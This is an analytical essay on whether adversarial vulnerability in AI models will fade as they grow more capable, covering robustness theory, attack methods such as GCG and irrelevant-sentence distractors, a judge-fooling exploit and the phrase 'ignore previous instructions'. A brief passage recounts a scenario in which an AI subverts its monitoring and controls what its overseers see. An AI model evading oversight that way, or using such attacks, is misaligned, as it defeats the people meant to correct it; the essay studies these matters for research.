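# The argument that adversarial vulnerability will disappear as AI models become more capable

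## The argument and the terms it needs

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a machine-learning model to fail on inputs that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. Researchers first documented it in image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, and later found it in speech recognisers, game-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) points out that more than a decade of work has produced no reliable defence. Some people still expect the problem to go away by itself. They think that a model that can be misled by an odd sentence or a few altered pixels has not understood its task, and that the larger models companies are building anyway will understand it.

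A typical case comes from mathematics problems. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added short irrelevant sentences to such problems and gave them to reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem step by step before they answer. One addition was "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives". It more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, although it leaves the problem exactly as it was, and a pupil who could solve the plain version would presumably solve the other. The attack was also cheap. A program searched for misleading sentences using a weaker model, DeepSeek V3, and the sentences it found carried over to stronger ones such as DeepSeek R1, where Rajeev and colleagues report a rise of more than 300% in the likelihood of a wrong answer. (A relative figure like that leaves open how often the models went wrong. An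 error rate that climbs from 1% to 4% has risen by 300%, and so has one that climbs from 20% to 80%.)

Language models that grade other models' answers can also be fooled by answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), researchers submitted only an opening such as "Thought process:" as the answer, and in the worst cases the graders accepted 80% of these submissions. The same researchers built a grader, Master-RM, that accepted almost none, so targeted work did fix this particular weakness.

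### Terms

An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses to make a model fail, rather than one the model meets by chance. The cat sentence qualifies because a program searched for it. Many embarrassing failures do not involve adversarial inputs. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, while the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved nine. No attacker chose those puzzles to make GPT-5.5 fail. The model could not yet do the task, so it fell short in capability, which is performance on ordinary, non-adversarial tasks. Researchers usually measure capability by benchmark scores or, in games, by playing strength.

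Adversarial robustness is how well a model performs on the worst inputs that an attacker can find within stated limits. Those limits, called the threat model, cover what the attacker may change, what it can see of the model and how many attempts it gets. In the experiments of Howe and colleagues, the attacker could only add a set number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) to the end of a text. One of their attacks tries random sets of ten tokens until one works or it runs out of attempts. Another, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's internals to estimate which token swaps are most likely to push the model towards the wrong answer, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. A model may withstand random tokens but fail against GCG, so calling a model robust means little without stating the threat model.

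The attack also has to leave the correct answer unchanged. A spam email with ten stray tokens at the end is still spam, but some edits would change the correct label, and then the model would not be wrong to change its answer. Howe and colleagues designed two of their tasks so that the attack could not change the correct label, and they checked a sample by hand in the others.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked examples, on which the model fails. Studies differ in what they count. For tasks where the model sorts texts into two classes, Howe and colleagues use

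attack success rate = (examples right before the attack and wrong after it) ÷ (examples right before the attack).

Leaving out the examples that the model already got wrong keeps robustness separate from capability. One of their tasks is to tell harmless chatbot replies from harmful ones, and their smallest model gets about 59.4% of these right with no attacker present. If an attack flips half of the model's correct answers, it flips 297 of 594 in a set of 1,000 texts, an attack success rate of 50%. Counting every wrong answer instead would give 703 failures, including 406 that the model got wrong without any attack. The largest model of the same family gets about 68.8% right. If the attack flips half of its correct answers too, the attack success rate is still 50%, but the share of all answers that are wrong falls from 70% to 66%. Measured that way, robustness would seem to have improved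 with size when only ordinary accuracy had.

For requests that a model should refuse, the same team counts only those the model refused before the attack. A second language model judges whether the first model answered them afterwards.

Scale means model size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. The computing power a model uses to answer a question or choose a move is a separate quantity. Reasoning models use it to work through intermediate steps, and Go programs use it to look ahead.

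A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its safety training was meant to prevent. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. Some writers use "prompt injection" more broadly. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) apply it to a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. Adversarial training means attacking a model and then training it on those attacks so that it learns to handle them.

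### The steps

The argument that capability will bring robustness has four steps.

1. A model that falls for an input which would not fool a competent person lacks some understanding of its task.
2. Scale supplies understanding.
3. Humans have that understanding, and humans are robust.
4. Sufficiently capable models will therefore be robust, without any work aimed at making them so.

Researchers with no stake in the conclusion often take the argument's first step. In *Adversarial Math Word Problem Generation* (2024), changing the numbers in maths problems cut the accuracy of one model, WizardMath, from 89% to 20%. The paper suggests that such models may not grasp the underlying concepts and may rely on patterns from their training data. It also acknowledges that the original problems may have leaked into that data, in which case the 89% overstated the model's ability. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025),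 which tests models on slightly altered versions of familiar puzzles, likewise treats wrong answers as a sign of "something deeper".

The second step draws on the record of language models, which have improved at many tasks as developers made them larger. Howe and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that many capabilities may be "continuously unlocked with increasing scale", and they examine whether robustness is one of them.

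As for the third, most people share the intuition behind the cash-drawer example. Schneier and Raghavan attribute human resistance to instinct, social norms, workplace training and a habit of stopping when something feels off, though they acknowledge that people are fooled all the time.

The conclusion follows if the first step holds without exception. If every model that falls for an adversarial input lacks understanding, then a model with full understanding never falls for one, and scale only has to produce that understanding. But the examples support a weaker claim, that models which fall for these inputs usually lack understanding, and this doesn't imply that models with understanding usually resist them. Suppose that ninety of a hundred models lack understanding, ten have it, and attackers can mislead all hundred. A misled model then probably lacks understanding (the odds are nine to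 one), even though the models that understand are just as easily misled. Step 3 is meant to close this gap by presenting humans as the known case of a system that both understands and resists. If humans turn out to be less robust than they seem, the argument loses evidence it needs to close the gap.

The conclusion also covers only mistakes that a competent person would not make, so capable models could still be misled by inputs that would mislead the person too. Some recent attacks may use such inputs. *Seirênes* (2026) trained a small model of about four billion parameters to write misleading hints for maths problems, and the hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both far stronger than the model that wrote them. The hints typically begin with a valid step and then introduce a fallacy. A good student might also be misled by them, so a model's failure on these problems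 is weaker evidence that it lacks understanding than a failure caused by an irrelevant remark about cats.

### Three versions of the conclusion

People who say that capability will fix the problem can mean quite different things by it, and different observations would count against them.

The strongest version of the argument is that scale alone is enough, so training a bigger model on more data will also make it robust. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set out to test this idea in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by examining whether gains in average performance lead to good worst-case performance. Two kinds of observation would count against it. One is a highly capable system that still loses to a simple attack. Wang and colleagues' example is KataGo, a superhuman Go program that a far weaker opponent can trick into losing. The other is a family of models that differ only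 in scale and whose attack success rate does not fall as they grow. Proponents can always answer that the models were still too small, so the claim is testable only if they specify a level of capability and a threat model.

A more cautious version of the argument says that vulnerability will disappear when greater capability is combined with the safety training that developers already give their models before release. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a hope one might have for the usual way of building models, and asks how large a gap would remain. This version would be undermined if attackers kept breaking more capable models about as easily as before, even though each had the standard safety training of its day. It would also be undermined by evidence that robustness improves only where a company has added extra defences. Both tests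 require deciding which training is ordinary, which is difficult. The paper calls adversarial training a common part of safety training, but it is clearly work aimed at robustness, and step 4 said that no such work would be necessary. Anyone who counts it as ordinary has therefore given up part of the original argument.

The last version assumes a fixed attacker. It predicts that a given person with a given budget, or a given attack program with a given amount of computing power, will do worse and worse against successive models. Rerunning the same attack against each new generation and finding no drop in its success rate would refute this version, but a cleverer attack that breaks the newest model would not. This version is therefore the easiest of the three to defend, but also the least comforting, because it leaves open whether real attackers will improve.

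### Who believes it

Many people first expected this of image classifiers, supposing that one as capable as a human would no longer be fooled by a little static. They later expected the same of chatbots. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies, who leads attacks on major companies' models at the UK AI Security Institute, says that when he entered the field, people thought slightly smarter models might understand the situation well enough to refuse whatever the attacker tried. He does not think such understanding has been the main source of progress since.

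The expectation also appears in forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, imagines a model released in July 2027 that could help terrorists make a bioweapon but is "extremely robust to jailbreaks", so they get little use out of it while it stays on the company's servers. A month later in the story, officials hear that the jailbreaks of earlier models "have been hammered out". That wording suggests deliberate work, and the scenario does not claim that capability alone solved the problem. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025), a study of how attackers and targets of differing ability fare against each other, cites Kokotajlo and colleagues as foreseeing models that nobody can jailbreak, but objects that they give no empirical evidence. It still finds some support for the expectation, because safeguards are getting stronger and smarter models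 are better at following safety guidelines and working out what a user wants.

In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, who also worked on the KataGo attack, asked whether the first models capable of serious, large-scale harm would still be "stupid enough" to fall for today's simple jailbreaks. He called the answer far from obvious. Some 10,000 papers on adversarial examples had not solved the problem, but more computing power and data had solved other problems that had resisted researchers for more than a decade.

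Much of this testimony comes from people who doubt the belief or set out to test it, and who describe it as something one might hope for. It shows that the expectation is familiar in the field, but not how many researchers would defend the strongest version in writing, and they may be few.

### Where the views part

The deficit view is that models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they lack capability, and that scaling will provide it. People who hold this view take humans as proof that understanding brings robustness, and they expect models to become robust as they understand more.

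The separate-property view is that robustness differs from capability, because ordinary training rewards good results on typical inputs and does little to improve results on the worst ones. On this view, a model can become superhuman and stay fragile until someone directs training or research specifically at robustness.

The relative view is that vulnerability depends on how capable the attacker is compared with the model. Scale then helps only if models improve faster than attackers, who can use better models too.

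The first disagreement is over what causes the failures. If the cat sentence works because a model lacks some concept, more capability removes the cause, but a model whose training never penalised mistakes on rare inputs could keep making them at any size. The second is over whether people are robust or only seem so because nobody can attack a person the way a program attacks a model, with endless retries against a copy that never changes. Results from scaling models up so far should settle part of the dispute, provided that the studies separate attack success rates from ordinary accuracy. How attackers improve matters most to the relative view, since a defence that doubles the resources an attack needs achieves little if attackers' resources double over the same period.

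## The case that capable models will become robust

One of the plainest statements of the deficit view appears in the comments on Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. The essay argues that superior information processing matters less the further ahead one has to plan, so an AI chief executive would have a smaller edge over humans than an AI engineer would. The comments turned to the attack on KataGo, and two commenters disagreed about what it meant for larger networks.

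One of them thought that robustness is much harder to get than ordinary performance, and that scale alone would not produce it. The other replied that nobody knew this. KataGo was tiny, with perhaps ten million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The little research on how robustness changes with scale suggested that it improves, and a mathematical theory implied that networks much larger than today's would be enough. Researchers had published a huge number of papers on defences, but hardly any defence had lasted more than a year or two before somebody broke it. The commenter took this as a hint that a robust small network may be impossible, and said the field felt like other research areas that scaling had solved or was about to solve.

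This is a better argument than "smart models won't be stupid", because it explains why past defences failed. If small networks cannot be robust, then thousands of papers on making them robust were bound to fail, and their failure is no reason to be pessimistic about large networks. But as the first commenter replied, defences would also have failed if the problem were just as hard at every size, so the record doesn't justify optimism. The comparison with other problems has a similar weakness. Scaling has solved some stubborn problems (Adam Gleave has drawn the same comparison), but the argument needs evidence that robustness resembles those problems more than the ones scaling hasn't solved.

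The first commenter also objected to comparing parameter counts across domains. KataGo had few parameters by the standards of language models, but it was a strong player, and on the deficit view vulnerability comes from a lack of capability rather than a lack of parameters.

The first commenter then cited data on image classifiers. Most classifiers fall near a single line when their accuracy on ordinary test pictures is plotted against their accuracy on a natural shift, meaning pictures from a different source that no attacker has tampered with. Those trained on much more data sit above the line, so they lose less accuracy than their ordinary scores would predict. Two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions, scored roughly 60% and 63% on the ordinary pictures and about 53% and 55% on the shifted ones. On adversarial perturbations, however, adversarial training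 helped far more than extra data did, and most of the models trained on extra data did worse than the trend.

So a model can become much better at handling unfamiliar pictures without becoming much better at handling adversarial ones. This is a problem for the view that both abilities come from understanding. But the comparison was about more data, while the claim was about bigger models. The commenter noticed this and assumed that increasing data and increasing model size would have roughly similar effects, but the theory the other side had cited implies that they do not.

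### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, under certain assumptions, a network that fits noisy training data closely must be either very large or fragile.

Their measure of fragility is the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

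|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

holds for every pair of inputs. Consider a network that gives each picture a score near +1 for "cat" and near −1 for "dog", and decides by the sign. If a picture of a cat scores 0.9, an attacker has to lower the score by 0.9 to change the answer. With L = 1, every picture that gets the other answer is at least 0.9 away. In the units of the theorem two unrelated pictures are typically at least 1 apart, so the attacker would have to go most of the way to a different picture. With L = 100, the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.009, and a change too small to see might be enough.

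Although a small L guarantees resistance to small perturbations, a large L doesn't prove that an attack exists. L depends on the steepest spot anywhere in the space of possible inputs, which may not be near any picture that matters. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit its data perfectly while being almost flat on average.

The theorem also requires noise in the labels, meaning randomness that the picture does not determine. Without noise, the labels might follow a simple smooth rule that a small network could represent, and the theorem would not hold. The requirement is realistic, since *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. A network fits "below the noise level" if its training error is lower than the noise would allow for a network that had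 learned only the true pattern, which means it has memorised some of the noise.

For n training examples with d numbers each (the pixel values, say) and a network with p parameters, Bubeck and Sellke prove that any such fit has

L ≥ roughly √(nd/p),

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the fit goes.

The proof starts with one fixed function, chosen before anyone has looked at the data, and labels that are coin tosses, +1 or −1. It assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of very many inputs is nearly constant over most of the space. For example, the share of heads in ten thousand coin tosses depends on every toss, yet is almost always close to one half. Such a function cannot be near +1 on a large share of the pictures and near −1 on another large share, so at least one of those two regions has probability below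 about exp(−d/L²). To fit the data, the function needs a sizeable fraction of the n pictures to land in that region, and the chance of this is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

A network is not one function, though. Training can choose among all the functions its parameters allow. Rounding each parameter to a fine grid leaves a finite number N of distinct functions, and log N grows in proportion to p, apart from logarithmic factors. The chance that at least one of them fits is then at most about

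N × exp(−nd/L²) ≈ exp(p − nd/L²).

Unless p is at least about nd/L², this is practically zero, and no smooth fit exists. Rearranging that condition gives the bound on L. Real labels are only partly random, but a network that fits them below the noise level has to match some of the random part, and the same argument applies there.

The second column below gives the bound for 50,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the standard research dataset CIFAR-10. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so nd is about 154 million. The third column gives the bound for twice as many pictures.

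| Parameters | Lower bound on L, 50,000 pictures | Lower bound on L, 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 78 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 150 million | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 300 million | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In classical theory, about 50,000 parameters suffice to fit 50,000 labels. At that size, the guarantee for the cat that scored 0.9 can extend at most about 0.016. The limit rises to 0.23 with 10 million parameters and to 0.9 with 150 million. Fitting the labels smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting them.

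### What the theorem gives the deficit view

It gives solid support to one half of the commenter's argument. If the assumptions hold, a small network that has fitted its noisy data cannot be smooth, however it is trained. This applies even if it is trained to imitate a large network, a common way of shrinking models. Bubeck and Sellke also note that experiments had consistently found larger networks to be more robust, with gains beyond those in ordinary accuracy.

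The other half of the argument, that a large enough model will be robust, does not follow. Even if the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is 1, training can still produce a network with a constant of 1,000. Wu and colleagues say that extra parameters are necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient.

Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit that exists once p reaches about nd, but it gives little support to the deficit view. They place a small smooth bump at each training example, with height equal to the label, and add the bumps together. The resulting function fits every label and has a modest Lipschitz constant, but it is a lookup table. It returns zero at a distance of 1 or more from every training example, and in their setting nearly every new example is that far away. The parameters let the function memorise the labels smoothly, but it learns nothing that applies to those new examples,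 which falls short of the understanding that the deficit view refers to.

The table also shows why more data and bigger models cannot stand in for each other here. Doubling the pictures at a fixed network size raises the bound by a factor of about 1.4, and a developer who doubles both leaves it exactly where it was. "Scale" in the deficit view usually means more of everything. For the theorem what counts is parameters *relative to* data, and a company can increase its models a thousandfold without improving that ratio at all. (More data may of course help in ways the theorem doesn't cover.)

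The theorem also does not apply to networks that do not memorise the noise. Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping, which ends training once the error has fallen to the noise level, and they cite experiments in which it helped. A network trained that way might be smooth at a moderate size, so even the claim that size is necessary holds only for networks that fit their data very closely.

### From the theorem to real networks

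Bubeck and Sellke try to connect their result to practice in a passage they call "highly speculative". They use earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Networks below a certain size got about 10% of the digits right under attack, no better than guessing. Accuracy jumped to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% by 3 million. The law would put the threshold between 1 and 10 million parameters, which is inexact but much nearer than the classical rule of one parameter per example.

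The curve supports the claim that adversarial training needs a large enough network. Proponents of the deficit view could fairly cite it, but the experimenters had trained all of these networks on adversarial examples, so it doesn't show that size alone makes a network robust.

The paper applies the same reasoning to ImageNet, a standard collection of about 14 million photographs with roughly 200,000 numbers each. Neighbouring pixels are so closely related that real photographs vary in far fewer ways, so the paper replaces d, the count of numbers per photograph, with an "effective dimension" roughly 100 times smaller. By this estimate, a robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks for ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion at the time, so perhaps there were no robust ImageNet models simply because nobody had built one large enough.

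Whether the law explains why robust models did not yet exist depends on the effective dimension, d. The paper cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet but warns that such estimates may not suit the theorem. With d = 40, the law requires about 560 million parameters, well within the range that researchers had already trained. If that estimate is right, something other than size was keeping the networks fragile.

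Dropping isoperimetry also changes the answer. Wu and colleagues prove a version for any data in a bounded space, and the bound becomes

L ≥ roughly √(n/p).

This bound doesn't depend on d, so for the 50,000 small pictures, about 50,000 parameters bring it down to 1, whereas the original law required about 150 million. This doesn't contradict Bubeck and Sellke, since a theorem that makes fewer assumptions usually gives a weaker bound. But real pictures may not satisfy isoperimetry, and Wu and colleagues think the weaker bound fits practice better. They report that a network with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. At that size, the original formula with d equal to the full 3,072 would require L to be at least 12.

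If they are right, image classifiers passed the required size long ago, so defenders of the deficit view must explain any remaining fragility by something other than size.

Their other bound does not depend on the size of the network. Any function that fits the noisy data has L of at least roughly n^(1/d), because enough noisy examples in a limited space will include near neighbours with different labels, and a function that fits both must be steep between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that very large datasets can harm robustness, and they suggest reducing the training data in some cases. However, the effect needs an enormous n. For 50,000 pictures and d = 3,072 the bound is about 1.004, and with an effective dimension of 40 and a trillion examples it is still only about 2. The bound is therefore a weak argument against scaling, except for data that vary in very few ways. The same paper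 also proves that for some kinds of data a smooth and accurate function can't be learned without a huge number of examples, so the theory does not settle whether more data is good or bad.

All of these results concern the training examples, whereas an attacker starts from a new picture. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic open problem", and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up. One of their results shows how far performance on the training set can flatter a network. Let σ² be the noise level, E the ordinary training error and ρ the distance an attacker may move a picture. Then the network's worst-case error on new pictures exceeds its worst-case error on the training pictures by at least

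σ² − (√E + Lρ)².

If σ² = 0.10, E = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.10 − 0.25², or about 0.04. The gap arises because memorising noise lowers the error on training pictures but cannot help with new ones. More and colleagues also review evidence of robust overfitting, where continued adversarial training keeps improving results on attacked training pictures while results on attacked new pictures get worse. A large network that resists every attack on its training pictures may therefore still fail on new ones.

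The theorem applies even less directly to language models. Distance between pictures is easy to define, but there is no obvious space of numbers in which the sentence about sleeping cats is a small step. Nobody knows what to use for n and d either. If each token in a trillion-token training set counted as one example, with an effective dimension of only 10, the original law would call for ten trillion parameters. A defender of the deficit view could therefore keep arguing, for a long time to come, that models are still too small.

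### Seeing the way people see

Another argument for the deficit view concerns the features a model uses to recognize objects. Researchers can make images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled in with elephant skin. People nearly always answer "cat". Many earlier classifiers classified such images by texture, but larger vision models trained on more data use shape much more often.

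This fits the first two steps of the argument well. A small perturbation changes the fine detail in a picture of a cat but not the cat's outline. If earlier classifiers were fragile because they relied on fine detail, a model that relies on shape, as people do, should be harder to fool. The idea that "scale supplies understanding" would also predict this shift toward shape, since the larger models learned it without being explicitly taught.

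But a picture of a cat with elephant skin is not an adversarial input, because nobody searched for the version most likely to fool a particular model. A classifier could prefer shape on every such picture and still change its score greatly in response to a tiny, carefully chosen change in the input. The Lipschitz constant measures that sensitivity, not which features the classifier prefers. The shape results are good evidence that some failures of understanding shrink with scale. They bear on attacks only to the extent that attacks exploit the same failures, and the comparison of natural shifts with adversarial perturbations suggests that often they do not.

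### Models that nobody can jailbreak

For language models, the best-known version of this expectation is in the scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a model that is "extremely robust to jailbreaks" but is less clear about why. The company releases this model in July 2027 as a cheaper version of Agent-3. In April, the safety team working on Agent-3 puts less emphasis on the usual defences against misuse, because the company does not plan to release Agent-3 itself. The team may have completed those defences for the cheaper version before its release, or that version may have become too capable to trick.

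The threat model is also narrow, because the robustness covers only attackers who are limited to sending the model prompts. After an outside evaluator retrains the same model on biological weapons data, it looks "scarily effective" at helping amateurs design a bioweapon, and the government in the story worries about what would happen if someone stole its parameters.

The closest description of a model nobody can jailbreak is in the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*. In 2028 the company releases Agent-5, a system far beyond any human in every field, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) demonstrates that it would "always refuse malicious requests by bad actors". By then Agent-5 has subverted the company's monitoring and controls what evidence its overseers see, so readers have some reason to doubt the demonstration. Even someone who accepts it could still expect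 every model before Agent-5 to be breakable.

The scenario's line about jailbreaks is best read as a guess by informed people who were mainly writing about something else, so it would be unfair to press it too hard. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario and has done robustness research, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it is. He thinks specific hypotheses are worth spelling out even when a particular one is unlikely. It is also too early to check the guess. Davies reported in December 2025 that every frontier system his team tested could still be jailbroken, but this doesn't contradict the story, which doesn't have the problem solved until the middle of 2027.

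### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

Some of the sharpest critics of deep learning agree with the deficit view that a model that falls for a silly input has not understood its task. They point out that such failures persist even though developers have scaled models up enormously, and conclude that scale produces an imitation of understanding and will not lead to general intelligence.

The two camps therefore disagree about the second step, whether scaling produces understanding, and cite the same failures as evidence. Optimists see a fooled model as unfinished, while critics see it as proof that the whole approach is wrong. Neither camp gives much weight to a third possibility, that a model might understand its task and still be easy to fool. In that case, scaling would not bring the robustness optimists expect, and critics would keep underrating models that can do the work.

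## The case that robustness is a separate property

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, averaged over a large collection of typical examples. For an input x with correct answer y, and with E standing for the average, training minimises

E[loss(x, y)].

An attacker exploits a different quantity. If the attacker may change the input by any δ that the threat model allows, a developer who wanted robustness would minimise

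E[max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)].

A model can perform extremely well on average and terribly under attack. Suppose it fails on a set of inputs that make up only one in a billion typical examples. A training run of 50 million examples has about a 95% chance of containing none of them, and a single one would barely change the average. But if some of these inputs lie close to ordinary ones, an attacker can find them by searching.

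FAR.AI argued from this gap in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), with the attack on KataGo as its main example. It expected worst-case performance to keep lagging behind average performance. Its subjective odds were 20% that somebody solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that it happens afterwards and 35% that nobody ever does. It described itself as "deeply uncertain" and also found the deficit view plausible, since today's systems have glaring flaws that truly intelligent ones might not have.

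The two formulas show only that ordinary training could leave such flaws in place, since a model that had learned exactly the right rule would score perfectly on both. The argument that robustness is a separate property therefore depends on some reason to expect training to produce a different rule, and researchers offered several in 2018 and 2019.

### Patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers are fragile because they have learned real patterns in their pictures. They define a feature as any number computed from a picture, such as how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. It is robust if that correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make, and non-robust if the attacker can erase or reverse it.

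To test whether such features exist, they started with an ordinary classifier and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked a new class, usually a wrong one, and changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier reported that class. They then labeled the picture with the new class, so a picture that any person would call a cat might be labeled "deer". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

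The fresh network scored 63.3% when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% for a network with ordinary training data. If the pixel changes were meaningless noise, the fresh network should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing.

In a second version the new label followed a fixed rule, so every cat was labelled "deer", every deer "dog" and so on. This is a harder test, because the visible animal now predicts the wrong label perfectly. A network that relied on what people see would call real cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The fresh network classified 43.7% of real pictures correctly and gave the rule's label for only 16.2%. It had mostly learned from changes that people can't see, and what it learned also worked on natural pictures.

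The same team then tried to remove the non-robust features. They took a classifier that had undergone adversarial training and, for each training picture, altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same internal activity in that classifier. The new picture kept the features that the robust classifier used, while its other features no longer said anything about the label. Ordinary training on these filtered pictures gave a partly robust network:

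| Training method and pictures | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, filtered pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The first two rows differ only in the pictures, so ordinary training does not always produce a network that collapses under attack. It does so when the pictures contain useful patterns that are easy to alter. (The filter itself came from a model with adversarial training, so the robustness in the second row still goes back to work aimed at robustness.)

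This is a problem for the first step of the deficit argument, which treats a fooled model as one that has failed to learn. The classifier that calls an altered cat a "deer" is responding to a pattern that real deer have. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that these patterns are more than quirks of one training set, and suggests that people may miss them because their eyes are less acute or their minds can't take in detail spread across a whole image. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post on the same research, says that on this account training is "too smart" rather than "too dumb".

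A defender of the deficit view can answer that the classifier has learned to predict labels without learning what they mean. Anyone who has the concept of a cat knows that an animal with a cat's outline and a trace of deer in its pixels is still a cat. This answer is fair, but it makes the second step harder to defend, because scale makes models better at predicting, and non-robust features help with prediction as much as any others. Something else has to make the model rely on the features that people use, and Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers will have to build human preferences into training explicitly.

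### The published replies

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of comments that the online journal Distill published on the paper. The most damaging was *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran constructed adversarial inputs that fool a classifier without using any pattern in the data, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about real images. At least some vulnerability is therefore a defect that a better model might not have. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that useful non-robust features are enough to keep models vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

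Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the pixel changes had also introduced some robust features, and that a network could get a small amount of accuracy from them when the new labels were random. This makes the 63.3% result weaker evidence. The 43.7% result is less affected because, when a fixed rule assigns the new labels, the robust features point to the wrong answer.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raised the further objection that the fresh network had merely copied the old one. The pixel changes came from the old network, and training on enough of a model's outputs can reproduce the model. Ilyas and his co-authors answered that the result held even when the two networks had different designs, so the fresh network could not have copied the old one's parameters. They argued that it must have copied the features instead, which would have helped on real pictures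 only if the features were good ones. Their answer seems stronger than the objection.

The cause of adversarial vulnerability is still an open question. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. If this explanation is right, adversarial inputs would again be closer to defects.

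### Why more data does not help

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy model that can be calculated in full. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 × y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

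A single weak feature is nearly useless on its own, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean at 0.03 × y and shrinks the noise's standard deviation by a factor of √10,000 = 100, to 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only if the noise shifts it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

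Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.06, which is tiny beside noise of size 1 and would go unnoticed in any single feature. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes its mean from 0.03 × y to −0.03 × y, and the same classifier is then right 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

One might hope that the classifier relied on the weak features because it had too little data to know better. In this model the opposite is true. With unlimited data, a learner would know all of these probabilities exactly, and the most accurate thing it could do is combine every feature, weighting each by how strong its evidence is. The resulting classifier still fails:

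| Classifier | No attack | Weak features shifted by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best possible combination of all features | 99.95% | about 0.6% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Ordinary training favors the classifier in the middle row. Choosing the one in the bottom row lowers ordinary accuracy by nearly five points, which only makes sense for someone who expects an attacker. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, in this model, any classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ is right at most 19 × δ of the time under attack, so a classifier that is at least 99% accurate without an attacker is at most 19% accurate with one.

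Greater capability might also improve the strong feature, as when larger vision models rely more on shape. The toy model suggests that the improvement would have to be very large. When the weak features average 0.03, the best classifier treats them together as evidence with odds of about 66 million to one. To classify correctly under attack even half the time, it would need a strong feature that was wrong only once in about 66 million examples.

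Tsipras and colleagues built this model so that no classifier in it can be both very accurate and robust. Real tasks may not force that trade-off, and they mention people as the usual counterexample. But the view that robustness is a separate property doesn't depend on the trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues describe another simple task in which one rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile rule because its loss doesn't favour the robust one.

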